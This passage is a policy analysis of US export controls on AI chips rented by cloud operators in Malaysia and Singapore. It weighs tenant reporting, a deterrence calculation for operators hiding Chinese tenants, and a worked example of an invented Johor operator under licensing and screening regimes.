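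A list of customers and the compute they rent can reveal a company's plans even if nobody reads its data. A pharmaceutical firm, for example, may not want its cloud operator to tell a foreign government how much it is spending on a new project. The regulator could limit this privacy risk by asking only for the customer's owner, the number of chips and the rental dates, and only for rentals above a threshold. It would need to see programs or data only in the few cases where those facts made no sense.

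The 2024 programme's reports are harder for host governments to accept than its forms. An operator serving Malaysian ministries would have had to tell Washington which ones it served and how they used their computers. Prime Minister Anwar already objects to American courts' power over data held by American cloud companies. As a compromise, Malaysia's regulator could keep the full records and give Washington only those of large tenants with Chinese owners. The law Malaysia is considering could provide for this, whereas its 2025 permit deals with chips that leave the country or pass through it. Washington would have to trust the regulator, and joint inspections like the one at Megaspeed in Singapore could help build that trust.

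Operators also have a reason to look away, since the tenants they are supposed to report pay their bills. A penalty deters an operator that thinks only of money if:

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from hiding the tenant

An operator might rent 800 B300s to a hidden Chinese tenant for about $50 million a year. If BIS caught it, the operator would lose the next 1,000 chips it planned to buy, worth $63 million a year in rent. If it could easily find another tenant, and the Chinese one paid 10% more, hiding the tenant would gain it only about $5 million, and an 8% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the gain would be the full $50 million, and the chance would have to be 80%.

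If BIS inspected one operator in five each year and found hidden tenants half the time, an operator hiding a tenant would have a 10% chance of being caught that year. That is enough to deter cheating when the market is busy but not when it is depressed, so the Western customers whom Asian operators are now seeking matter to enforcement as well as to the operators' lenders. A clear promise of leniency could also persuade operators to report a tenant they had misjudged. In its May guidance on advanced chips, BIS pointed exporters to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

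### A Malaysian operator under each system

Consider an invented operator in Johor with 4,000 B300s and an order for 1,000 more, which Malaysian banks will use. At 4 bits a B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so the operator can supply Chinese companies with 222 of them before it reaches the 12 million threshold. Its present tenants are:

- Malaysian hospitals and a university, with 1,300 chips
- a Malaysian reseller, with 300
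- an American software company, with 1,200
- a Chinese online shop that recommends products, with 400
- a Chinese developer of language models, with 800

The table below compares a country-wide licence alone with two forms of screening. The November rule combines the first column with much of the second.

| | Country-wide licence only | Screening with a cap | Screening with supervised renting |
|---|---|---|---|
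| 1,000 new chips for local banks | Wait for BIS | Arrive without a separate licence once BIS has approved the operator | The same |
| Hospitals, university and American company | Carry on | Carry on after an identity check | The same |
| Reseller | Carries on, perhaps with a hidden Chinese user | Must name its customers | The same |
| Chinese online shop | Carries on | Carries on, on separate machines | The same |
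| Chinese developer | Keeps all 800 chips | Keeps 222 | Keeps 800, with reports and the risk of suspension |

On its own, the country-wide licence delays the Malaysian banks but doesn't affect the Chinese developer, whose chips are already installed. BIS could put pressure on the operator when it next applies for a licence, but only if the operator wanted to expand and BIS asked about existing tenants. The cap directly restricts the developer and frees 578 chips, which brought in about $36 million a year. The operator could offer some of them to the banks while it waits for new ones.

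The reseller is the hardest case. If its 300 chips all serve one hidden Chinese developer, their combined TPP is 16.2 million, which is over the threshold. A check before shipment would miss this if the reseller signed its lease afterwards. Under screening, the operator would notice that a supposed seller of small cloud accounts was running all 300 chips on one job for weeks. The operator could then demand the customer's name and end the lease if it got no answer. A reseller that divided the chips among several invented customers might still avoid detection.

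An honest operator would choose between the systems largely on speed. A 38-day wait for a licence, the 2023 average, would cost it about $6.6 million in rent on 1,000 chips. If approval as a trusted operator took six months, the delay would be about as long as for five separate licences, so approval would be worthwhile only for a company that expected to order often. BIS could remove most of that disadvantage by continuing to process ordinary licences while it examined the operator.
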